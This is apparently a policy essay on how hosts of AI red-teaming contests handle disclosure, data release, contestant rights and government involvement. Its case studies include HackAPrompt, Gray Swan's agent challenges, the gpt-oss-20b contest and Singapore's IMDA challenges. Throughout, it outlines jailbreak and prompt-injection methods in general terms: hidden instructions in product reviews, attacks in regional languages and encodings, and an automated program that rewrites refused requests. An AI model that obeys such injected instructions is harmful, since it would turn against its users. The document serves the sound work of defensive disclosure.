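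Sometimes even 30 days is far too long. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes what happened after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Within days, US officials heard that researchers had jailbroken the model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and the company cut off public access. Few contest findings will be this serious, but a host needs a way to reach developers within hours when one is.

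Different disclosures need different deadlines, so neither 30 nor 90 days works well for all of them. The host should notify every affected developer within days of confirming an attack, even if the contest is still running. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that finders keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Thirty days seems a reasonable period. A contestant could then warn people that a product review can hijack a shopping agent, without publishing the review.

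The working attack could stay private for longer, until the developers have tested their fixes or 90 days have passed since the last developer received notice. In the CERT case, the 90-day limit would have given every company until 7 July 2025. A coordinator could extend the deadline if the attack was dangerous and still worked, but it should have to explain the extension publicly. Otherwise, a slow developer could keep the attack secret indefinitely.

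## Publishing attacks, code and contest data

When the developers' 90 days are over, the host of the shopping contest still has to decide what to publish. Besides the gnome review, it has the mock store, the code that judged each attempt, and aggregate results such as how often each agent obeyed a hidden instruction. It also has the text of every attack, a log of everything contestants typed, and perhaps a program that one of them wrote to generate new attacks.

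The host can treat these items differently. An attacker can learn little from success rates except which agent to try first. The mock store and the judging code let other researchers run their own tests, although an attacker could practise on them too. A working attack endangers anyone whose agent is still vulnerable to it. An attack generator is more dangerous, because it can produce new attacks after developers have blocked the old ones. The logs show how contestants improved their attacks but may also contain personal details.

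### From open data to private benchmarks

The organisers of HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest in which people tried to trick language models with text, released almost everything. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of more than 600,000 prompts from over 2,800 people. Most of the prompts failed, and only 7.7% of the 560,161 tried on the contest's practice page worked.

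Contestants had to make a model print a fixed, silly phrase or reveal a made-up key. The organisers chose these goals partly to avoid producing harmful content. Before the contest began, they told their 13 sponsors, including OpenAI, that they planned to release the data, but they gave companies no early access to it.

The organisers argued that jailbreaks were already easy to find online and that the data contained nothing harmful. The argument about harmful content is weaker than it looks, because the organisers also explained that an attacker could replace the silly phrase with a harmful request. The argument about existing jailbreaks applies better to familiar tricks than to new ones, and contestants had found at least one technique that the organisers believed was new.

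A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, had a similarly harmless goal. Contestants tried to extract a secret string from chatbots that other teams had defended. According to the data card for *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, the organisers published all 44 defences and 137,063 conversations. They accepted that the data might help people build stronger attacks or train a model to attack automatically, but thought the task was too narrow for this to matter much.

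Gray Swan was more cautious with its 2025 Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, in which contestants made agents leak medical records and overcharge for insulin. Its researchers selected up to five good attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, 4,700 in all. They kept these as a private benchmark to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning models to known attacks.

The abstract of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* mentions "releasing" the benchmark, which could mislead a hasty reader about this decision. Later, the paper describes plans to publish the test cases, apparently meaning the scenarios, and to keep a private leaderboard. It also includes a few sample attacks.

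Gray Swan published only some of the material from its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. It released the 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model, along with the test kit without the attack text, and shared other attacks privately with developers and the two government institutes. Dziemian and colleagues offer to run the full benchmark on request, and describe the most reusable attacks only in outline.

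The rule for choosing the 95 attacks protects closed models better than open ones. Attacks that beat Qwen worked 25% to 64% of the time on the other vulnerable models, which probably include open ones, so some of the 95 may work on other open models too. The 95 may also include attacks that sometimes work on closed models, because Dziemian and colleagues found it impractical to run each attack more than once per model. An attack that works one time in ten would usually fail in a single run, but it would succeed at least once in 30 runs about 96% of the time.

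### The gpt-oss-20b contest

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and modify. It also opened a $500,000 contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to find the model's flaws. OpenAI said in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that it would publish a report and an open set of tests based on validated findings after the contest. Neither seems to have appeared by December 2026, so most of what the public knows about the results comes from the contestants.

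*Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), a contestant's copy of the contest page, sets out the terms. Each team could enter up to five findings and had to describe its strategy, its tools and the threat it had found. Teams kept their findings in private datasets until the deadline on 26 August. This protected the ranking, because judges used timestamps to decide who had found something first and gave no novelty points for duplicates. Secrecy did little to protect users, because the terms set aside no time for a fix before publication, and a fix could not have reached every copy of the model already downloaded.

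The scoring encouraged contestants to make their attacks easy to run. Judges gave up to ten points for reproducibility, with full marks for a program that automatically demonstrated the flaw in several variations. Contestants could also earn points for open-source code, and the most points went to a package that other people widely adopted during the contest. Such code helps researchers, but it also helps attackers who don't want to write their own. Judges also gave more points for more severe and widespread harm, so the highest-scoring entry would also have most needed review before publication.

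OpenAI had a reasonable argument for this openness. Anyone with the model and some skill can train it to stop refusing, so a published jailbreak adds less risk than it would for a closed model. OpenAI had tried such training on the larger gpt-oss-120b, using biology and cybersecurity data, and found that even the modified versions did not reach its threshold for "high" capability.

This argument does not cover attacks that transfer to other models. Durner reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that one openly published entry also worked on a closed OpenAI model.

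The following month, OpenAI was much more secretive about its bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5. The nondisclosure agreement in *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The subject was more dangerous, and OpenAI could still change GPT-5 on its own servers, so delaying disclosure could be useful.

### The arguments for release and restraint

Other researchers need a contest's materials to check its results. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, for example, an AI judge scored whether each agent's reply had concealed the attack, and the attack passed if every score was above seven out of ten. Dziemian and colleagues based this threshold on earlier contests and did not tune it on the data from this one. Outsiders with the test kit can try a stricter threshold on new attacks, but they need the contest's own attacks to recalculate the published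 success rates.

Released attacks can also improve defences. Schulhoff and colleagues suggested using theirs to train filters that recognise attacks, and at least one later public collection of labelled attack prompts includes HackAPrompt entries.

Releasing all the attacks would most help people outside the large companies. Anthropic can study every successful attack on Claude from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, while a university group or a start-up gets only the kit and the 95 public attacks. It can ask for a run of the full benchmark, but it would not learn from the score which sentence fooled its agent. Gray Swan also sells AI security services, so it has a commercial reason to keep attacks that its competitors lack.

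The most obvious argument for restraint is that attackers can copy what they read. Publication can also spoil a benchmark, because a model trained to resist 4,700 known attacks may get a nearly perfect score and still fail against a new one. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted their methods easily beat defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

Keeping a benchmark private solves only part of this problem. Gray Swan drew the indirect-injection benchmark from the same pool of attacks that it shared with developers, so a developer could train on part of the test even if none of it was published. From 6 May, contestants in the 2025 challenge were also allowed to share their attacks, so parts of that private benchmark may already be online.

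A host could withhold the benchmark attacks from developers as well, but then developers could not fix the flaws. Continuing to add new attacks is better. Gray Swan hopes to update the indirect-injection benchmark every quarter through further contests.

### Whether old attacks still work

Some attacks stop working when developers update their models. When Schulhoff and colleagues reran successful prompts from HackAPrompt, those that had beaten ChatGPT did poorly against a newer version, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI was working on the problem. Prompts that had beaten FlanT5, an open model that the researchers could run themselves, still worked about 90% of the time. An attack on an open model can keep working as long as people use old copies of that model.

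Newer models are not always safer. The private attacks from the 2025 challenge also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Gemini 3 Pro resisted old indirect injections better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But two of the three most successful strategies in that contest were forms of social engineering that Dziemian and colleagues say researchers have long known about. Developers may block a particular text without stopping other attacks based on the same idea.

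None of this shows that publication makes attacks stop working sooner. Most of the attacks that did worse on Gemini 3 Pro have never been public, and OpenAI was constantly updating ChatGPT anyway. A host could measure the effect by releasing a random half of a set of similar attacks and comparing how long each half kept working, but nobody appears to have done this.

Researchers reuse published attacks. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), a study of gpt-oss-20b, compares its own attacks with three published ones that the research team rebuilt. Two came from posts on X and one from a blog. The team asked the bloggers for their code, got no reply before the deadline, and wrote its own version from the public description. That version may have differed from the original, but the case suggests that a host gains little by withholding code if it publishes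 a detailed description.

There seems to be no public evidence that criminals have used an attack from a contest's released data, and no good evidence that they haven't. Someone whose AI agent obeys a hidden instruction is unlikely to find out whether the attacker copied it from a dataset. Developers could search their records of blocked requests for released attacks and publish the number of matches, which would be more informative than guessing.

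### Who owns a submission

At Pwn2Own, a winning exploit becomes the host's property. The host of a prompt contest usually needs only permission to store and test the attack, share it with developers, and perhaps publish it. The contestant can grant this through a licence and still own her text.

The SaTML organisers stated in the rules and the chat interface that contestants who used the interface agreed to let them use the conversations for research and possibly make them public. They then released the data under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the material if they keep the licence notice.

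In the gpt-oss-20b contest, Team Unit420 (2025) released its entry under CC0, which gives up copyright as far as the law allows, and wrote that this complied with the contest guidelines. The contestant's copy of the contest page only recommends a permissive licence, and only for optional tools, so a stricter requirement may come from the contest's full rules. A contestant who hoped to sell her software would want to know which licence is required before entering.

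Copyright can protect the wording of an attack if the wording is original enough, but it does not protect the method. The owner of the gnome review could object if somebody reprinted it, but not if a rival wrote a different review that worked the same way. A host that wants to keep a method secret therefore has to rely on confidentiality.

Confidentiality can also stop a contestant from publishing something she owns, as it did in the GPT-5 bounty. The Kaggle contest instead required a write-up, and some contestants used their entries to build a reputation as researchers. *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from the Munich machine-learning centre MCML, celebrates a team whose study of safety guardrails placed in the top 20.

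HackAPrompt's organisers named four winners as co-authors on their paper and published the leading teams' own accounts of their methods. Other hosts should offer similar credit, because many contestants compete partly for reputation. They should also let contestants stay anonymous, and should state in the rules whether contestants may publish entries that the judges rejected. A host that doesn't consider an entry to show a flaw has little reason to stop the contestant from publishing it.

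### Consent and personal data

The HackAPrompt practice page carried a notice that the organisers collected users' prompts and the models' answers for research. Anyone who objected could stay away or make a private copy of the page, which was a real alternative. But the notice did not mention publication, so someone who read it and not the contest's rules might have been surprised to find their prompts in a public dataset.

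Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0* calls the released data anonymised, but under the contest's rules the anonymisation did not cover personal details that people typed into their prompts. Schulhoff and colleagues published the prompts as collected, without having read all of them, and warned that the data contained inappropriate language.

The organizers released the practice prompts without any link to a user, but grouped the formal submissions by user. Grouping helps researchers study how people develop attacks, but one revealing prompt can identify the author of the whole group. Ungrouped prompts carry less of this risk but are harder to remove on request, because a contestant can't easily show which ones she wrote.

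The SaTML data card reports that the organisers found no sensitive personal attributes, but does not explain how they checked. The finding is plausible, since people have little reason to mention personal details such as their health while trying to extract a random string from a chatbot. Contestants who attack an email assistant are more likely to paste in real messages to make the attack convincing.

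A host should ask for consent to publication separately from consent to judging, because running a contest requires reading the entries but not publishing everyone's conversations. A contestant could then let the host publish her winning attack but keep her 900 failed attempts private.

Before release, the host should search the text automatically for email addresses, phone numbers, passwords and access keys. People can then read every entry in a release of 95 attacks, or a sample in a release of 600,000. The host should also show contestants what it plans to publish and give them, say, two weeks to object. It should remove bystanders' details whether or not the contestant objects.

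These checks have to happen before publication because removing data afterwards works badly. The host can correct its own copy and ask other websites to do the same, but it can't correct copies people have downloaded. European data protection law often gives people a right to have their data deleted, and this right can still apply when a code has replaced the person's name. HackAPrompt's organisers have since posted a second public dataset with about 16,900 entries, so there is more material to check.

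### Four questions before release

A host can decide what to do with an attack by asking whether anyone has fixed it, whether it transfers, how severe the result could be, and what publication would add.

The host should check whether an attack is fixed by running it repeatedly on the current version of the product instead of relying on the developer's assurance. For an open model, the host should assume that some people will always run the old version.

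The test for transfer should include open models as well as the participating companies' models. It also needs repeated runs, for the same reason that a single test could not clear the 95 Qwen attacks. If the host can't do 30 runs on every model, it can start with the most widely used ones and treat the untested models as vulnerable.

Severity should depend on the worst realistic use of the attack, which may be much worse than what happened in the contest. If wording that makes a model print a silly phrase also gets it to provide instructions for a weapon, the host should rate the attack by the harm those instructions could cause.

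The host should compare publishing an attack's exact text with publishing only a general description and sending the text privately to developers. If the host can do the latter and the description would let users protect themselves, publishing the text has to offer some further benefit. Publishing an attack that is already widely available online gives criminals little they don't have, but a well-organised copy might still help people who build filters.

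Severity should limit what the host may release, and the host can use the other three questions to decide what to do within that limit. Adding up scores for the answers would be a mistake, because a large benefit to research could then outweigh a catastrophic result, which few people outside the research team would accept.

### Applying the questions to three entries

Suppose a contestant made a translation bot print a joke. The developer has since replaced the model, and the prompt fails in all 30 runs on each current model the host tests. The worst realistic use is a minor nuisance, and the prompt would be a useful example for training filters. The host should publish it in full after checking it for personal data. Even if the prompt still worked on an old open model, the harm would be too small to justify withholding it.

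The gnome review is harder to judge. Suppose that after 90 days, four of the nine developers have blocked it, but the other five developers' agents still obey it fairly often. The review can cost people money, and a modified version might steal a customer list. The host should publish the success rates, the mock store, the judging code and a general description of the attack. It should send the exact text of the review to all nine developers and to outside researchers who agree to keep it private.

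Publishing the text as well would put more pressure on the five slow developers, but their customers would bear the risk. The host could instead extend the embargo and name the products that still fail. It should set a date to retest them so that the extension doesn't become permanent.

The last entry is a program that keeps rewriting a refused request until an open model gives useful help with a biological weapon. It also works on several closed models. Nobody can fix downloaded copies of the open model, and blocking one prompt would not stop the program from writing another. The host should withhold the program, its prompts, the model's answers and the conversations, and should delete any dangerous material it doesn't need as evidence.

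The organizer should immediately tell the affected developers and the relevant government institutes about the attack program. It can publish that the program exists and how experts confirmed that it worked. To allow some replication, it could let an approved outside team test the program on a secure computer and publish only whether the team reproduced the result.

This program could have earned high marks for severity, reproducibility and code under the gpt-oss-20b contest's scoring. A host that rewards such work needs a private way to submit it before the contest opens, and should let the contestant win without publishing a write-up.

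## Competitions run with governments

Governments have taken part in attack competitions as hosts, funders, judges, targets and recipients of findings. An agency often has several of these roles at once, and those roles can conflict. A host that sends a dangerous attack to a government institute has to trust the institute with it.

### How a government's role changes a contest

A government agency can authorise attacks on its own computers, just as a company can. Hosting a contest or paying for the prizes does not let it authorise attacks on a company's model, so contestants still need the developer's permission. An official logo on the contest page may lead them to overestimate their legal protection.

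A government agency can be a fairer judge than a developer because it usually has no product in the contest. But it may want its country's companies to look good, and an agency whose systems are the target has a reason to play down what contestants find. Even an agency that only funds the contest can influence which harms it covers.

Secrecy becomes a bigger problem when a government receives the findings. A company usually keeps a flaw private to protect its customers and its reputation. A government may also have political reasons to keep it private, or may want to use it against another country. But a public agency answers to legislators and is often subject to freedom-of-information laws, which give outsiders some way to get the findings released.

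### Hack the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense ran the federal government's first bug bounty from 18 April to 12 May 2016. It gave hackers legal consent to use specified techniques against five public websites, including defense.gov. According to the department's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016), 1,410 people took part and the first report arrived after 13 minutes. Of the 1,189 reports, 138 described valid and distinct vulnerabilities.

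Lemos's *Pentagon Bug Bounty Contest Uncovers at Least 100 Vulnerabilities* (2016) reported that contestants in the Pentagon's contest had to pass background checks. The Department of Defense hired HackerOne to run the event, and HackerOne could bring in a private firm for the checks. The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* explains that using an outside company also calmed fears that the Pentagon wanted to build a database of hackers. The department's lawyers had to decide whether government employees could collect bounties.

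The department's teams also spoke every day and had agreed beforehand what to do if contestants' activity outside the five websites required immediate defensive action. Engineers stood by to fix vulnerabilities almost as soon as reports came in, which left little time for anyone else to exploit them.

The pilot cost $150,000, and about half of that went to the hackers. The department estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million. That figure is a guess, since the department never bought such an audit, but its earlier security tests had missed all 138 vulnerabilities.

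Hack the Army followed in November 2016 and targeted the Army's recruiting websites. The U.S. Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon* (2017) reports that 371 registered researchers found 118 vulnerabilities. An attacker could have combined some of these vulnerabilities to cause a serious breach.

The most lasting result was probably a standing disclosure policy signed by the defense secretary. It gave anyone who found a security problem on a Department of Defense website clear guidance on how to report it legally, even when no contest was running.

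Hack the Pentagon is a good precedent for an agency that wants outsiders to attack its own AI systems, but it is less helpful when companies own the models. In 2016 the Department of Defense authorised the attacks, received the reports and fixed the flaws itself, so it didn't have to negotiate with a developer over who should be told about which flaws.

### The 2023 event at DEF CON

AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the first Generative Red Team event, at DEF CON in August 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI as the model developers. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

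The White House announced the event that May. Mislove (2023), an official in its science office, wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the office gave technical advice on the design. The organisers later thanked the office for its "sponsorship", so it may have contributed money too. The organisers based the tasks on the risks in the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so the government's priorities influenced what counted as a failure.

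Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks and could win an NVIDIA graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models.

The organisers planned to give the companies the data first so that they could improve their models. The public report appeared in 2024, at least four months after the event. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the report's summary. The organisers let their government, corporate and civil-society partners review the report before publication. Its authors included people from Cohere and Google, which both had models in the contest, though they described their analysis as independent.

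The judges accepted 76% of the submitted attempts to make a chatbot get its maths wrong, 61% of those to make it produce false geography and 45% of those to make it produce false statements about the law, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. Contestants submitted only 2,702 attempts, presumably their better ones, so these figures don't measure how often the chatbots make such errors.

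CyberScoop reported that the event showed wide gaps in the models' safety systems, while ITPro Today concluded that chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into errors. The published data did not identify the company behind each answer, so readers could not tell which models were weakest. A comparison would have been unfair anyway, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others systems with extra safety layers.

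The organisers of the 2023 contest also found that the most successful tricks, such as asking for a story, were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* welcomed the greater attention to process and rigour at the 2024 event. The 2023 contest is stronger evidence of large companies' willingness to let strangers attack their models in public than of the models' safety.

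### The American findings that stayed private

In 2024 Humane Intelligence worked with NIST, the US standards agency, on a two-round exercise. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reported that anyone in the United States could enter the online round and the best contestants would then attack office software in person. Humane Intelligence invited companies to donate access to their products.

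*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people took part in the online round. Contestants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser invent facts, and a television guide reveal spoilers. NIST (2025) explained that spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, so contestants could test whether a model leaks protected information without anyone handling real secrets.

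The second round took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a machine-learning security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The organisers chose the red team from the 30 highest scorers and divided it in two. Four companies or groups supplied the targets. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* identifies these as Meta's Llama, the Anote platform, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security product from Robust Intelligence.

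The red team reportedly found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, Llama explained how to join terrorist groups when contestants wrote to it in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Contestants also assessed NIST's framework of AI risks and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use. NIST therefore had a stake in the results, even though it had no model in the contest.

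The finished report remains unpublished. According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that it was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If so, the original decision probably dates from Biden's presidency, since Trump took office in January 2025. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been very difficult even under Biden.

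One anonymous participant suspected hostility to work on diversity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent department, Commerce, declined to comment. A political motive is plausible but unproven, since the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources and there is no public record of who made the decision.

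Humane Intelligence has also been careful in what it discloses about the exercise. Its staff co-wrote the paper by Kennedy and colleagues, which appeared a year later. The paper refers only to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner" in Arlington and does not give the number of flaws.

Despite the change of administration, NIST published a report on the wider pilot programme in November 2025. Its annotators examined 508 conversations from automated tests, red teaming and ordinary use. In the calibrated results, they recorded a broken guardrail 49 times and an intact one 218 times. The report covers spoilers, meals and travel plans, but not the attacks in Arlington.

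The four suppliers may have learned about the flaws at the event, because company representatives attended. Other companies that had built products on Llama did not have that chance and would have benefited from a warning about Marathi and Gujarati. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for much the same testing.

### Government institutes as judges

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, was named a co-judge of Gray Swan's 2025 Agent Red-Teaming Challenge but had a much smaller part than that title suggests. Gray Swan (2025) announced that the institute had joined on 2 April, during the last wave of attacks and four days before the contest closed. Gray Swan later credited the British institute with handling all the manual appeals, so the American institute may have done little judging and mainly added prestige.

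CAISI helped design the analysis for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which included models from American companies and from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. CAISI also runs its own comparisons and reported that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones. That finding may well be right, but a contest that ranks models from both countries should not depend on one government's judges.

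CAISI also plans to use the attacks it receives to advise on the design of future contests, so it may influence contests it does not judge.

### Singapore's two challenges

Singapore has been more open about its exercises. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, ran the first with Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 participants from nine countries tested four language models for biased stereotypes.

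Nearly 70% of the incidents found in Singapore's red teaming challenge were in regional languages, and 86.1% took only one prompt, according to Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*. IMDA published its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* in February 2025, about two months after the exercise.

The second challenge, in January 2026, was about applications that leak data. IMDA's Erica Liaw said in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) that the agency had moved from models to applications because citizens mostly use applications.

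IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes an invitation-only event with more than 80 contestants from Brunei, Cambodia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. An institute in each country was responsible for nominating five people. Contestants worked in English and one of 12 other languages: Malay, Khmer, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Lao, Burmese, Filipino, Korean, Thai or Vietnamese.

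Contestants had three hours to solve seven puzzles in English and the same seven in their regional language. Each puzzle imitated an application, such as a vending machine, and hid a code that the contestant had to extract. The codes differed from person to person so that contestants could not share them. The rules prohibited collaboration, brute-force guessing and attacks that overload a service, and IMDA gave guidance on how far contestants could use AI tools.

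AI Singapore developed one of the two models behind the puzzles and also nominated Singapore's team, which was an obvious conflict of interest. The competition's design limited the effect of this conflict, since contestants did not know which model they were attacking and judges had little room for favouritism in deciding whether a contestant had found the code.

IMDA sorted the attacks into four groups and published how often attempts in each group succeeded:

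| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Using gaps in a model's grasp of a language | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Using odd spellings or encodings | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Using politeness, authority or local custom | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Disguising the request as a task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

IMDA concluded that developers cannot rely on English-language safeguards in other languages. The figures for odd spellings and encodings strongly support this, but disguised tasks worked almost equally well in English and other languages, and social attacks worked better in English.

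The comparison also has weaknesses. Only about five people tested each language in each country, and the countries did not all attack the same model. Any contestants who did the English half first would have practised the puzzles before seeing them in their own language. In the most striking example, one innocent question in Khmer extracted a code immediately, while the English version took 58 attempts. But that is a single case, and IMDA found that the same prompt could fail once and succeed the next time.

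IMDA again published quickly. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) gave first observations in February, and the full report followed in June with advice for developers and examples of successful prompts. The examples revealed only worthless codes, although similar wording might work on a real application. Several governments sent observers, including the French and South Korean AI institutes, so IMDA would have had trouble hiding embarrassing results.

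### China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities

Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, nominated China's team in Singapore. The team's members probably had little to fear from China's rules on vulnerabilities, because they were attacking imitations. Those rules are a much bigger problem for a Chinese researcher who wants to take a zero-day to a foreign contest.

Three Chinese agencies issued the rules on 12 July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September. Digital Policy Alert lists them as still in force in *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) also include them in their guide to current Chinese law in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

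China requires companies that provide a product to report vulnerabilities in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a summary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun (Duan and Xie, 2021). The rules only encourage other people to report what they find. Foreign accounts often exaggerate the duty to report. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, for example, describes a requirement to report all discovered vulnerabilities to the state within two days.

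This distinction protects an independent researcher from a penalty for staying silent about a flaw, but it may do little to keep the state from learning of it. If she reports the flaw to a company covered by the rules, the company has two days to tell the ministry. Few companies can release a patch that quickly, so the ministry will usually know about the flaw while users are still exposed.

The rules mention contests explicitly. Anyone who reveals a vulnerability at one must do so truthfully and in a way that helps prevent harm, and must normally wait until the product's provider has dealt with it. Publishing earlier requires a joint assessment with the provider and a report to the authorities. Nobody may release tools made specifically to exploit vulnerabilities, and the Ministry of Public Security must approve any publication during major national events.

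The rule that most affects foreign contests bars people from giving undisclosed vulnerabilities to any overseas organisation or individual except the product's provider. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a vulnerability in Windows may report it to Microsoft but may not give the exploit to Trend Micro, as Pwn2Own requires of its winners. Duan and Xie list no ban on entering foreign contests. In practice, she could compete lawfully only if the host let her report directly to the vendor and never received the details.

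People who find and publish vulnerabilities can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) if they refuse to correct a breach of the rules or if the breach has severe consequences. The authorities can also close websites and revoke business licences. The rules cover security vulnerabilities in network products, so they probably don't apply to a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot give rude answers, but they might apply to a prompt injection that makes an agent send out its user's files.

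### When a state keeps a flaw for itself

The main worry about these rules is that a state could use a flaw to break into other people's computers before anyone fixes it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) concluded that China's Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities that people submit to the government. The commission advises Congress on the risks China poses, so it is not a neutral observer, but the rules do make this kind of exploitation easy.

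An expert on the rules told The World (2024) that the reports go to an intermediate organisation whose members include military and intelligence services. The expert compared this to making American companies report flaws to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and then having the CIA and the National Security Agency work with CISA on its database.

Contests held inside China can raise the same concern. Lawfare noted that the 2023 Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, had moved from Western targets towards Chinese ones. China wants to depend less on foreign software, so it has a defensive reason to test its own. Lawfare pointed out that the findings could also help the security services spy on people who use that software.

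The United States also acquires zero-days for offensive use (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025, *Crash exploit and burn*). American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a vulnerability, and Recorded Future describes the process as generally favouring disclosure. That is better than having no process, and the United States has no general law like China's two-day rule. But outsiders rarely see the individual decisions, so they cannot verify much of this.

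AI contests create a similar risk on a smaller scale. Besides receiving contest attacks from Gray Swan, the American institute chairs a national-security taskforce whose initial members included the Defense Department and the NSA, according to NIST. There is no public evidence that the institute has given contest attacks to anyone for offensive use. But an attack that hijacks an email agent would be useful to an intelligence agency such as the NSA, which the institute already works with.

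A host can reduce this risk by telling the developer no later than it tells the government. A government can keep a flaw unfixed only if the developer doesn't know about it. If the host reports an attack on Claude to Anthropic and CAISI on the same day, Anthropic can start work on a fix whatever CAISI does.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena may not have met this standard for every company. Gray Swan gave both government institutes the full set of attacks, but it is unclear whether five of the nine developers received any. If DeepSeek received none, two foreign governments now have working attacks on its model that it has never seen. A Chinese observer could reasonably find that as worrying as Americans find the two-day rule.

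A written ban on offensive use is a second possible protection. It gives honest officials a reason to refuse a request from an intelligence agency, and it gives a court or legislature something to enforce. But a breach would probably be secret, so the host could also limit what it hands over. CAISI needs the text of some attacks to build tests, but an agency that only wants to compare products can use success rates instead, or send its tests to the host to run.

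The case for sharing attacks with governments is strongest when an attack could cause a disaster. A developer may not know how to judge a prompt that extracts advice on biological weapons, and a government may have the only experts who can.

### What a host and an agency should agree in writing

A government agency might offer to pay for the shopping-agent contest, help judge it and receive the results. The agency and the host should agree on terms before anyone attacks an agent, because the host will have much less bargaining power once it has spent the money.

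The agreement should state who owns each target and who authorized attacks on it. If the agency runs the event under the federal prize statute, contestants also need to know about the waivers and insurance it requires. As in Hack the Pentagon, both sides should know who can stop the contest if an attack leaves the mock store.

**Judging.** If the agency wants to judge, it should declare whether it has paid for, built or bought any of the models. Judges should see anonymous entries where possible. An official from a country whose companies are competing can advise on a disputed ranking but should not have the only vote.

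The host should list what the agency will receive from the competition, such as success rates, full attacks or contestants' names. Developers, including foreign ones, should receive the attacks no later than the agency does. The agreement should state what the agency may use the data for and which other agencies may see it, and it should rule out offensive use. The agency may not need contestants' names. If it insists on background checks, a private firm can do them and report only whether each person passed.

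Publication needs the firmest terms. NIST's rules for its generative AI challenges are a useful start. They let participants publish their own results as long as they don't imply government endorsement, and they require scientific publications to explain the limits of the tests. But under these rules NIST "may" produce reports, so the published rules don't require it to produce any.

A stronger clause would set a date, say six months after the contest, on which the host may publish its own report without the agency's approval. The agency would have 30 days to comment. It could ask the host in writing, with reasons, to remove a working attack or personal data. It could not object on the grounds that the findings were embarrassing or that an election had changed the government's priorities. The host should keep a complete copy of the data, since it could publish little if only the agency had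 the results.

An agency may refuse to give up its veto. If contestants are attacking military systems, it might have a good reason, and the host could accept a longer delay with an independent reviewer. A veto is hard to justify for an exercise on meal planners or shopping agents, and the host should consider finding another sponsor.

Contestants should be able to read the agreement before they enter. In 2024 NIST would not release its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). An agreement may contain company secrets, such as a model's release date, which the host can black out. But commercial secrecy is no reason to hide which agencies will receive a contestant's work or whether the public will see the results.
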